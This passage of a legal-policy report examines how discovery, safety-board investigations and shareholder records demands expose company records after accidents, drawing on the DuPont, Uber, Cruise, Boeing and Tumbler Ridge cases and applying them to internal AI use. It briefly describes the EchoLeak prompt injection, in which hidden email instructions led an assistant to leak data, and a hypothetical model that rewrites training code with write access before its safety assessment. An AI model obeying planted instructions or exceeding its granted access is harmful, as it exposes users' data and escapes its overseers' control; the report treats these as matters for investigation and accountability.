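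Hood could pull an old switch from a car, buy a new one from a dealer and compare them on a bench. A plaintiff in an internal AI case couldn't make that kind of comparison independently, because nobody outside a developer can buy the version of a model that its engineers were using in a given month. The plaintiff would need the company to have kept that version, or good records of it, and to hand over what it kept.

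### DuPont and the farmer's cattle

The DuPont case depended much more on documents. Wilbur Tennant raised cattle near Parkersburg, West Virginia, beside a creek that ran from a DuPont landfill. His animals were dying, many with blackened teeth and tumors, and in 1998 he took videotapes of them to Rob Bilott, a lawyer in Cincinnati who normally defended chemical companies. Bilott filed a federal suit in 1999. DuPont answered with a report in which six veterinarians, three chosen by the company and three by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), attributed the animals' illness to poor care by Tennant.

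In 2000 Bilott read a letter from DuPont to the EPA that mentioned a chemical he did not recognize. This was PFOA, which DuPont called C8 and used to make Teflon. Bilott asked for every document DuPont had on it. DuPont refused, and he obtained a court order. The company then sent him more than 110,000 pages, some 50 years old, according to Nathaniel Rich's 2016 account in the *New York Times Magazine*.

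The files contained decades of health research. DuPont's scientists had known since 1961 that the chemical enlarged the livers of laboratory animals. In 1981 the manufacturer 3M told DuPont that the chemical caused birth defects in rats. DuPont then checked the babies of seven women who worked with it, found that two had eye defects, and did not tell the public. By 1984 the company knew that the chemical had reached local drinking water. In 1991 its scientists set an internal safety limit of one part per billion for drinking water. That year DuPont measured about three times that amount in one local supply, whose users had no way to know.

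Tennant settled in 2001 for an undisclosed sum. In many cases, that would have kept the documents secret, but Bilott had already sent regulators a letter of almost a thousand pages, with exhibits drawn from the files. DuPont asked a court to bar him from sharing what he had found, and the court refused. If it had agreed, the EPA might have waited years longer for the evidence.

In 2004, the EPA accused DuPont of illegally withholding information about PFOA's risks, including a 1981 test showing that the chemical had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. DuPont settled in December 2005 for $16.5 million: a $10.25 million penalty and $6.25 million for environmental projects. This was the largest civil administrative penalty the EPA had ever obtained, but Rich put it at less than 2 percent of DuPont's profits from PFOA that year.

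Private suits cost DuPont far more. Bilott brought a class action for local residents in 2001. In 2004 DuPont agreed to pay $70 million, offer filters to six water districts and fund an independent panel of scientists to study whether PFOA caused disease. Almost 70,000 people gave blood, and by 2012 the panel had found a probable link to six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. Thousands of residents sued. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, which had taken over DuPont's Teflon business, settled about 3,550 of those cases for $671 million. In 2023 DuPont, Chemours and another successor agreed to pay $1.185 billion to public water systems across the country over contamination by PFOA and related chemicals.

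The records of the birth defects stayed hidden for about 19 years and those of the polluted water for about 16. The biggest payment to local residents came 17 years after they came out. If a DuPont executive in 1984 had foreseen the $671 million settlement exactly, 33 years of discounting at the 10 percent rate in the earlier worked example would have reduced it to about $29 million, a small price for staying in a profitable business.

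### Discovery as a kind of regulation

In both cases private lawyers found what a federal regulator had missed. NHTSA had asked GM in 2007 about the large number of airbag failures in Cobalts but did not get an explanation. Zambrano (2020), in *Discovery as Regulation*, argues that American law partly depends on private lawyers doing this work. Congress often relies on private plaintiffs to enforce statutes on matters such as employment, competition and the environment. Zambrano argues that discovery in such cases does the job that subpoenas do for an agency. It deters violations by forcing companies to disclose large amounts of information, and it affects how they organize their operations and run internal investigations.

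Critics object that discovery costs too much. Federal judge Thomas Hardiman quipped that if he had absolute power, he would abolish it in cases worth less than $500,000. Zambrano replies that critics make the wrong comparison. If a private suit stands in for public enforcement, a court should compare the cost of discovery with that of a similar agency investigation, and count the benefit to everyone the statute protects. A request that seems too expensive for a dispute over one car could be worth the money if it leads to the recall of two million.

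Stancil (2018), in *Discovery and the Social Benefits of Private Litigation*, had already questioned whether anyone can do this calculation. Stancil accepts that discovery sometimes exposes serious wrongdoing, but argues that this does not mean more discovery is better. The social benefits are extremely hard to measure, and plaintiffs pursue their own interests, which match society's only by chance. The Melton and Tennant cases support both writers. Each suit uncovered a danger to thousands of people, and each family then settled, as it was entitled to do. The public benefit in the DuPont case came largely from Bilott's decision to write to regulators, which the rules of discovery did not require. Famous cases are also a biased sample, since few people write about suits in which discovery found nothing.

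Zambrano's argument fits internal AI use only in part. It concerns statutes that Congress meant private plaintiffs to enforce, which the California and New York AI laws are not. A judge weighing a document request in an ordinary negligence suit would therefore have less reason to count enforcement of SB 53 as a benefit of granting it. Agencies can also demand records on suspicion alone, while a plaintiff needs an injury first. The comparison with an agency investigation is still useful because, without routine inspections, the realistic alternative to costly discovery may be no examination of the company's records at all.

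### The Tumbler Ridge suits

Discovery may soon show how OpenAI made a safety decision. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then shot six people dead at the local secondary school and killed herself. She had used ChatGPT, so the suits that followed concern a public product rather than internal use. But like a suit over internal use, they depend on what OpenAI's staff knew and decided in private.

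The basic facts came out through the press. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed that about a dozen OpenAI employees had discussed in June 2025 whether to alert Canadian police to Van Rootselaar's descriptions of gun violence, and The Decoder summarized the report in *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI banned her account but did not contact the police. She opened a second account, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town in April.

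It is less clear who made the decision. Fortune's (2026) summary of the *Journal*'s report attributes the decision against a referral to the group of employees, while The Decoder attributes it to management. In 30 complaints filed on September 2, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. One complaint alleges "on information and belief" that the team's head, Chris Lehane, or someone under him made the decision and that Altman ratified it. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision and denied that public relations played any part.

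Discovery could largely settle this. The messages from June 2025 should show who recommended what, and the people who wrote them could be questioned under oath. OpenAI's policy would also matter. The *Journal* reported that the company judged that the account did not meet its criteria for an imminent threat. If the messages show that trained investigators at OpenAI disagreed and executives overruled them, a jury could treat that as evidence of carelessness, and perhaps of conscious disregard for safety. Messages showing that staff struggled in good faith with an ambiguous case would help OpenAI.

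OpenAI has tried to move the dispute to Canada. The parents of a critically wounded girl sued in March (Associated Press, 2026), and the families of seven victims sued in California in April. In September the company filed dozens of motions asking the federal court there to dismiss the cases, arguing that they involve British Columbia's police, schools and gun laws, and that the witnesses and records are in the province. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes its claim that the province's interest "far outweighs" California's. That argument is fair for the police and medical records, but less so for evidence about a decision made inside a San Francisco company.

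The choice of court could matter as much as the evidence. The families' law firm told CP24 (2026) that the estates of the murdered children cannot claim damages from OpenAI in British Columbia, and that in most cases their relatives cannot recover anything either. A company sued there could have its worst internal messages read out in court and still pay very little. The provincial government also sued OpenAI in September, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

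On December 3, US District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that OpenAI and Altman had not given specific, compelling reasons for sealing Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT. She found a "blanket" request especially inappropriate because the press had already published many of the conversations. The magazine *Mother Jones* had described some of them in September and November. OpenAI had cited the continuing police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but the police had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. OpenAI also had not shown that the federal Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' messages, applies to ChatGPT.

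Corley ordered the release of the conversations on December 8, except those about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The two sides have 14 days to meet and work out a narrow proposal for sealing that material. Corley refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content because ChatGPT's replies to someone who said she was a minor are a central issue in the case.

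A developer trying to seal records of its internal AI use would have better arguments than OpenAI had here. It could argue that the records would reveal trade secrets and security weaknesses that an attacker might exploit, and a judge who withheld instructions for making explosives would probably withhold those too. But it would have to justify each redaction, and the date a model got write access is hard to defend as a trade secret. Corley's order covers the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT but not the messages in which OpenAI's employees debated whether to call the police.

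## What do official investigations find after an accident?

Plaintiffs have to pay for discovery and wait for it, so government investigators often get a company's records first after a serious accident. Safety boards investigate why the accident happened so that others can prevent similar ones, while regulators and prosecutors, such as the Federal Trade Commission staff now examining Anthropic and OpenAI, investigate whether anyone broke the law. Both kinds of investigator have examined companies that ran self-driving cars under their own internal rules.

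The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the best-known American safety board, investigates transport accidents, determines their probable causes and recommends changes. It can't fine anyone or force a company to adopt its recommendations. Federal regulations describe its investigations as having "no formal issues and no adverse parties."

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo, hit her at 39 mph while running an automated driving system that Uber was still developing. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed.

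The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and cameras, phone records, company documents and interviews. The system detected Herzberg in plenty of time but kept changing how it classified her.

| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What happened |
|---|---|---|
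| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detected her, and the system expected no conflict |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Unknown object or vehicle, changing several times | The car continued at about 45 mph |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | The system still expected her to stay out of the car's path |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The system planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | The system recognized an emergency and held back braking for one second |
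| 0.2 | Bicycle | The system sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Vasquez began to steer |

Two design decisions explain most of the confusion. Whenever the system reclassified an object, it did not use the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that Herzberg was steadily crossing the road. Its design also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

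The one-second delay was also deliberate. Uber worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently for no reason, so in an emergency the system waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, it would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision within its braking limits. If it couldn't, it sounded an alert and slowed gently rather than braking hard to soften the impact. During automated driving, Uber also turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking, whose radar interfered with Uber's.

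The design therefore depended on an attentive operator, and Uber had rules to keep operators attentive, including a ban on phone use. Managers could check compliance by watching video from a camera that faced the operator, but they did so rarely, usually after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and fired nine. NTSB investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash. She spent 34 percent of the drive looking down toward the center console, where she had put her phone, and her phone records showed that she was streaming a television show.

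In the fall of 2017, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing.

An investigator might look for similar facts after an accident involving internal AI use. Uber had a sensible rule, the operator broke it, and nobody looked at the evidence in the company's files. Uber also had warning from earlier crashes. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, most of them minor. Arizona officials told the NTSB that they had not collected any safety information from companies testing such cars.

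The board named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs. It recommended that federal regulators require safety self-assessments from companies testing automated cars, and that Arizona review a company's safety plan before letting it test.

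Uber made safety changes before the final report came out. It stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had removed the braking delay, turned the Volvo's emergency braking back on and put a second person in each car. Investigators had told the company about safety problems as they found them. In Uber's own simulation, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the crash. Uber had an interest in that result, but the changes address the faults that investigators found.

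### Who answered for Herzberg's death

Prosecutors cleared Uber eight months before the NTSB published its conclusions. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney for neighboring Yavapai County. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and gave no reasons. She sent the case back to the local office to consider other charges and recommended an expert analysis of what the operator could have seen.

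Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the *Arizona State Law Journal*. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that her lawyers disputed the account of the phone, saying the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another. They also argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car alone.

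Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, so no trial examined the company's responsibility. Uber lost its Arizona operation because of the crash, but prosecutors punished only the operator. The managers who removed the second operator and seldom checked the videos faced no charges. In the February example, a similar outcome would punish the engineer who was supposed to watch the model, but not the people who let it run before the assessment.

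### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a subsidiary of GM, was already selling rides in driverless cars in San Francisco when one of its cars injured a pedestrian on October 2, 2023. A car with a human driver hit the woman first and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which braked, ran over her and stopped. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, and the car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

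Cruise's staff learned of the dragging within hours. Luu, a software engineer who published notes on a later investigation, writes that an engineer reported at 3:45 a.m., in a chat channel with 77 employees, that the car had moved forward after the collision. By the time Cruise met officials later that morning, more than 100 employees knew that it had dragged the woman.

Cruise planned to play officials a 45-second video and let them ask questions. It held separate meetings that morning with an adviser to the mayor, with NHTSA and with the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Connection problems apparently interrupted the video in all three meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives a different account of the department's meeting, stating that the footage shown there ended when the car first stopped. That afternoon, city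 police, fire and transport officials watched the whole video without interruption and asked about the dragging.

NHTSA received the full video the same day, but Cruise's written reports were incomplete. NHTSA's *Consent Order* explains that a company had to describe what happened before, during and after a crash within one day, and update the report on the tenth day. Cruise left the dragging out of both reports and first reported it on November 3. According to Luu, the paralegal who filed the ten-day report had checked for updates, but nobody had told them to add the dragging.

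The omission came out because several outsiders knew parts of what had happened. *Forbes* reported the dragging on October 6, citing a local politician. The DMV heard about it from another agency, which Bloomberg News identified as NHTSA, and obtained the full video on October 13. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services, had requested information on October 5 and received the video two weeks later. Cruise employees said the commission had earlier declined an offer of the video, but a CPUC staff member declared under penalty of perjury that Cruise had never offered it to them.

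Outsiders would probably have fewer chances to compare accounts after an accident during internal AI use. The woman's injuries, the marks on the street and the city's emergency crews all provided evidence of what the car had done. If a model damaged another company's servers, the victim would see the damage, but the developer might be the only one with a record of how it happened. Under California's AI law, incident reports also go to one office and are kept from the public.

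The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. It said the cars weren't safe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. Cruise published the firm's report in January 2024. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators but said the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them.

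The investigation produced an unusually detailed public account, but Cruise chose and paid the investigators, and they did not interview any regulators. Their report also contains contrary evidence, at least about Cruise's dealings with the press. The Autopian quotes an internal message from the report that describes senior leaders as leaning toward "not sharing unless we're backed into a corner."

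Federal prosecutors took a harsher view of the written report to NHTSA. In November 2024 they charged Cruise with providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, and Cruise accepted responsibility. Quinn Emanuel's conclusion would have been a poor guide to how prosecutors saw the case. The charge doesn't prove the firm wrong, though, since the firm focused on the oral briefings and companies often settle to avoid a trial.

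Prosecutors also gave Cruise credit for cooperating. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* notes that the company published the findings, made witnesses available and shared some privileged documents. The prospect of leniency can therefore persuade a company to be open even with people who may punish it, though Cruise offered to cooperate only after learning that the government was investigating.

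### Small fines and a large loss

Cruise paid three penalties for its incomplete reports:

- The CPUC imposed $112,500 in June 2024. Claims Journal (2024) explains that this was the maximum, $7,500 for each of the 15 days during which Cruise withheld information.
- NHTSA imposed $1.5 million in September 2024 and required regular reports on Cruise's software updates, traffic violations and safety measures.
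- Federal prosecutors imposed a $500,000 criminal fine in November 2024 and agreed to defer prosecution for three years.

These add up to about $2.1 million. The company paid nearly four times as much, $8 million, to settle with the injured woman, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident* (2024). SFist also reports that the CPUC rejected calls for an independent investigation.

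Cruise's commercial losses were far greater than its fines. It stopped all its driving nationwide, recalled 950 cars and lost its chief executive. It laid off 24 percent of its workforce, according to Jobs & Hire (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that GM's purchase of a majority stake in 2016 had valued Cruise at $1 billion. The fines came to about 0.2 percent of that valuation. In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

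The incomplete reports explain only part of this. GM explained its withdrawal by the cost of expanding and by growing competition. The DMV also had safety grounds for the suspension, so Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had described the dragging on the first morning. But Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound," and an early admission would at least have removed one of the DMV's two reasons for it.

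The suspension probably deterred companies more than any of the fines did. It came 22 days after the accident, while the fines took between eight and 13 months, and it stopped Cruise from earning money. A company doesn't need to be good at weighing small risks to fear that. California's AI law gives the state no comparable power over internal use, because a developer doesn't need a permit to use its own model. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is closer to what Cruise paid NHTSA than to what it lost by having to stop.

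### Keeping the safety board's conclusions out of court

If Herzberg's family had sued Uber and gone to trial, the jury could not have read the NTSB's conclusions. A federal statute bars the use of any part of an NTSB report as evidence in a suit for damages over an accident the report discusses. The statute would not protect a company from fines or criminal charges.

The NTSB's regulations apply the bar only to the board's own report, which contains the findings and the probable cause, and not to its investigators' factual reports. The NTSB released more than 400 pages of reports and documents on the Tempe crash two weeks before it met to decide the cause, according to Fortune (2019). A plaintiff could have tried to introduce the factual reports under the ordinary rules of evidence, and hired an expert to draw the same conclusions as the board.

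The main argument for the bar is that it encourages people to be candid. Investigators needed Uber's help to understand its software. The company gave them a large set of data, replayed what the sensors had recorded and explained why the system delayed braking. If a plaintiff could have read the board's verdict to a jury, Uber's lawyers would have had a strong reason to tell its engineers to say as little as possible, and other companies might have missed lessons that could save lives.

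Another argument is that a company should, in fairness, have a chance to challenge the evidence used to make it pay. Lawyers don't cross-examine witnesses in an NTSB investigation as they would at a trial, yet jurors might treat the board's opinion as conclusive.

But the bar also makes it harder for victims to hold a company accountable. Taxpayers fund the official analysis of an accident, which is often the best available, yet the people injured have to pay for their own. A family that can't afford good experts may settle for less, which reduces what the company expects to pay for carelessness. The public can also reasonably object to a jury deciding who was at fault without hearing from the most expert and least partisan investigators.

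The bar doesn't protect what witnesses say, which weakens the candor argument. If an engineer admits to the NTSB that nobody checked the videos, that admission may appear in the public file, and a plaintiff's lawyer can then ask about it under oath. The engineer already has a reason to be guarded, and it's hard to know how much more guarded they would be without the bar. The NTSB can also issue subpoenas, and much of the Tempe evidence was recorded automatically by machines.

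A reasonable compromise for AI would be to keep an investigation board's opinions out of damages suits but publish as much of the factual record as possible. This would weaken deterrence only slightly, because plaintiffs most need to know that the company caused the harm and that records of it exist. Keeping the facts confidential too would be much worse for plaintiffs. However, developers would have stronger grounds for secrecy than Uber did, because details of a model's permissions and monitoring could help an attacker.

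### What an AI investigator would need

After an accident caused by an AI agent, almost all the evidence is in computer records, and the company may hold the only copy. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out which records an investigator would need.

The paper's analysis starts from three types of cause. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, such as its training data or standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an ambiguous task or a web page with malicious instructions hidden in it. Cognitive errors are mistakes in how the agent notices, interprets, decides or acts, though the term isn't meant to imply that agents think like people. One accident can involve all three. For example, an agent might leak private data because its developer didn't filter its inputs, someone planted an instruction in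 an email, and the agent mistook that instruction for a request from its user.

To find out which causes apply, investigators would need three sets of records:

- Activity logs contain the agent's instructions, the information it read, its written reasoning and its actions, with timestamps.
- System documentation describes the exact version of the model and its surrounding software, how the developer trained it, and what changed in each update.
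- Tool records show what the agent could reach, how it got access, what it tried to do and what errors occurred.

An initial incident report could contain the less sensitive information, with private details removed. The developer would keep the rest in case investigators request it. After a severe accident, investigators might also need to rerun the events on the same version of the model, perhaps on the developer's premises.

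Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show how far public information falls short of this. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data. Public notices described the attack but did not explain exactly why the assistant followed the instructions, so outsiders couldn't tell whether Microsoft had fixed the underlying problem or only blocked one version of the attack.

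In the February example, these records could help with the plaintiff's hardest problem, connecting something the model did before the assessment to the damage in May. Tool records would show when it got write access, and the activity logs would show which training code it changed. But the company would have to keep them long enough. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic stored business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. If a developer kept its internal logs for only 30 days, the records from early February would be gone by mid-March, about two months before the accident.

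The paper recommends keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period if an investigation becomes necessary. It recommends a longer initial period where accidents are more likely or could be more serious, which surely includes any agent that can rewrite training code. Longer storage costs money and raises privacy concerns, but those concerns should be smaller for internal use than for a public chatbot, since the logs mostly record the company's own work.

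Even with complete logs, investigators could not take an agent's written reasoning as proof of why it acted, because that reasoning doesn't always reflect how the agent reached its decision. Regulators may also lack the expertise to interpret the records. Uncertainty about liability discourages companies from documenting and sharing incidents. The NTSB faces the same conflict between candor and accountability, but in Tempe the car's recorders were already running, while an AI developer can often decide what to log.

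Ezell and colleagues want governments to set up secure reporting systems, require companies to keep and share important records, and develop the technical skill to investigate causes, as they have in aviation and finance. One way to do this would be a standing board, like the Cyber Safety Review Board that the US Department of Homeland Security created in 2022 to study major hacks. In 2024 the board published a highly critical report on the Microsoft security failures that had let Chinese hackers read US officials' email. But the board could not issue subpoenas, and the department dismissed its members in January 2025. An AI board would need subpoena power, because a developer that refused to cooperate might hold the only evidence. It would also need some independence from the administration in power, because otherwise a company could hope to outlast the board.

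## What can shareholders force a company to reveal?

Delaware law, under which both Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, lets shareholders demand some company records without a lawsuit if they have some reason to suspect wrongdoing. Unlike injured plaintiffs and safety boards, who usually get records because someone outside the company was hurt, shareholders don't need an injury. Their right mostly covers what the company's directors saw, and in the February example the directors may have seen nothing.

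### From suspicion to lawsuit

A shareholder starts by making a books-and-records demand under Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law. The demand is a written statement, made under oath, that explains the shareholder's purpose and describes the records wanted. Investigating possible mismanagement is a proper purpose. If the company refuses, or doesn't reply within five business days, the shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to order an inspection.

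The shareholder must then show a "credible basis" for suspecting wrongdoing. Mitchell (2026), in *City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc*, calls this the lowest burden of proof in Delaware. The shareholder needs only some evidence that wrongdoing is possible, even if it isn't likely. The Delaware Supreme Court (2020) also rejected a company's argument that the suspected wrongdoing must be something shareholders could successfully sue over.

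Shareholders demanding a company's records can use news reports as evidence, even when the reporters' sources are anonymous. McCarter & English's *A New Playbook for Books and Records Demands* describes a March 2026 ruling on this point in a case about the media company Paramount. The Delaware Supreme Court also refused to categorically exclude evidence that emerges after the demand, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Signals Flexibility in Section 220 Actions*. Both points would help an investor in an AI developer, because the first sign of a hidden breach could easily be an employee talking to a reporter.

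If the records suggest poor oversight by the directors, the shareholder can bring an oversight claim. This is a derivative suit, in which the shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf and any money goes to the company. A board normally decides whether its company should sue. To take over that decision, the shareholder must usually show that at least half the directors can't judge the matter fairly, for example because they would probably be liable themselves. The complaint has to show this with specific facts, before any discovery. Few shareholders could do that without first inspecting the company's records.

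Even with the records, most oversight claims fail. Under the *Caremark* decision of 1996 and later cases, directors are liable only if they made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting central risks to the board, or if they had such a system and consciously ignored its reports. In either case, the directors must have known they were failing in their duty, so carelessness isn't enough.

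### What a board has to monitor

For years these claims almost never survived a motion to dismiss. Chief Justice Leo Strine's opinion in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made them more credible. The case concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose 2015 listeria outbreak killed three people. The company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workers, according to Foley's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*.

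Blue Bell's managers had received warnings about contamination, but the board's minutes did not show that anyone had told the directors. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing the subject and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The company argued that it had complied with food regulations, but the Delaware Supreme Court said this did not show that the board itself was monitoring safety. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream, so the directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it.

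An AI developer's directors could hardly argue that the safety of its models is a side issue. Internal-use rules also strengthen the argument that directors must monitor safety, because Delaware courts are more willing to find a duty to monitor legal compliance than a duty to monitor ordinary business risk. SB 53's quarterly reports to directors on employees' safety concerns further support that argument.

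But a board can satisfy the duty with a fairly weak system. Frantz Ward's *Boards, Executives, and the Law* (2026) contrasts two cases. The directors of SolarWinds, a software company that suffered a major hack, had assigned cybersecurity to two committees, which discussed the risk but never reported to the full board before the attack. The court dismissed the claim against the directors. In 2025 the court let a claim proceed against the directors of a drug company whose board had no committee for drug regulation and no process for seeing regulators' warning letters, although violations had accumulated for five years.

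In the February example, California's required safety channel would probably protect the directors. It would be evidence that they had a reporting system, and a quarterly report might not reach them before the accident in May. A shareholder would have a much better case if the directors had read in March about the missed assessment and done nothing.

### What Boeing's board discussed

The case over Boeing's 737 MAX is the best example of what an inspection can reveal. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which was prone to false readings, and Boeing had left any useful description of the software out of the pilots' manuals.

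Boeing shareholders used Section 220 to obtain more than 44,100 documents, totaling over 630,000 pages. Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, used these records and the shareholders' complaint to reconstruct how the board had handled safety. At this stage a judge has to accept a complaint's specific allegations, and no trial later tested them.

None of the five committees on Boeing's board was responsible for airplane safety. The audit committee handled risk in general but never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX while Boeing was developing it. In August 2011 the board approved the project after asking about engines, schedules and contracts. According to three people who were there, no director asked how larger engines would affect the plane's safety. Employees could take safety complaints to an internal review board, but it had no way to report to the directors.

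The records are most revealing about the months after the first crash.

| Date | Event | What the board did |
|---|---|---|
| October 29, 2018 | A Lion Air 737 MAX crashes, killing 189 people | Nothing |
| November 5 | Chief executive Dennis Muilenburg sends a half-page email calling the planes safe | Asked for no further information |
| November 23 | Management holds a call about the crash | Attendance was optional, and nobody took minutes |
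| December 16–17 | Regular board meeting | Allotted five minutes to a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters |
| February 24–25, 2019 | Regular board meeting | Postponed any internal investigation |
| March 10 | An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashes, killing 157 people | Held a call three days later, after regulators had grounded the planes |
| April 28–29 | Regular board meeting | Spent about two and a quarter hours on the 737 MAX |

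During these months, managers knew far more than they told the board. After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that MCAS would cause an average of one fatal crash every two to three years across the fleet unless the software was fixed. Boeing's own analysis matched this estimate. Muilenburg kept telling the directors that the plane was safe and blamed the Lion Air crew.

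Zurn ruled in September 2021 that the claim against the directors could go ahead on both grounds, that the board had set up no system for monitoring airplane safety and that it had failed to treat the first crash as a warning. Zurn also found evidence that the directors knew they were falling short. Five days after the second crash, director Arthur Collins suggested devoting a whole board meeting to quality. He reminded a colleague, David Calhoun, that every board meeting began with product safety at another company where they had both been directors. Calhoun later told newspapers that Boeing's board had met very quickly after the Lion Air crash and had considered grounding the planes. Zurn found both statements false.

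Zurn dismissed part of the shareholders' case, namely their claims against Boeing's officers and their complaint that the board had let Muilenburg leave with about $38.6 million in stock awards.

Two months after the ruling, the directors agreed to settle for $237.5 million. Their insurers had to pay all of it under the settlement terms quoted in The D&O Diary's *Boeing Air Crash Derivative Lawsuit Settles for $237.5 Million* (2021). The money went to Boeing, minus fees for the shareholders' lawyers. The sum was a record for this kind of case but only about 1 percent of the $22.5 billion that the crashes cost the company (Montgomery, 2022, *Chancery OKs Record $237.5M Boeing 737 Max Damage Deal*). Boeing also agreed to give employees a way to raise concerns and to add a director with aviation or safety experience, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Judge approves $237.5M Boeing settlement with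 investors over 737 Max*.

The suit probably changed boards' record-keeping more than it changed what they lose in lawsuits. Soon after the ruling, the law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) advised directors to document their oversight of safety in a form they could show to shareholders. Such records later helped Boeing's directors. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door blew off a 737 MAX in flight, and shareholders sued again. Zurn dismissed that case in August 2026 because the inspected records described detailed reports to the board on safety and manufacturing. She agreed with Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is," and rejected the shareholders' argument that so many reports of problems were themselves a warning.

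Boeing's own lawyers wrote *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* (Nelles, Traps and colleagues), which naturally presents the case as a success for good oversight. The directors did have a much better reporting system by 2024, but the panel still came off the plane. An AI developer's board could likewise receive excellent reports about its models and avoid liability without preventing an accident.

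### What Delaware took away in 2025

In March 2025 Delaware's governor signed Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which sharply reduced what shareholders can inspect. The law now limits "books and records" to nine categories. The most useful for an oversight claim are minutes of board and committee meetings and the materials given to directors in connection with actions they took. The others include the company's charter, its bylaws, three years of annual financial statements, and questionnaires about directors' independence.

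Emails and text messages are not on the list. Under the old law, a court could order a company to produce them when its formal records left important gaps, though the law firm Morris James (2026) describes them as "the exception and not the rule." Now a shareholder who wants anything outside the nine categories must show a compelling need for it. The shareholder must also have clear and convincing evidence, a high standard of proof, that the investigation can't do without those particular records. Under a separate exception, if the company lacks certain basic records, such as minutes, the court can order their closest equivalent.

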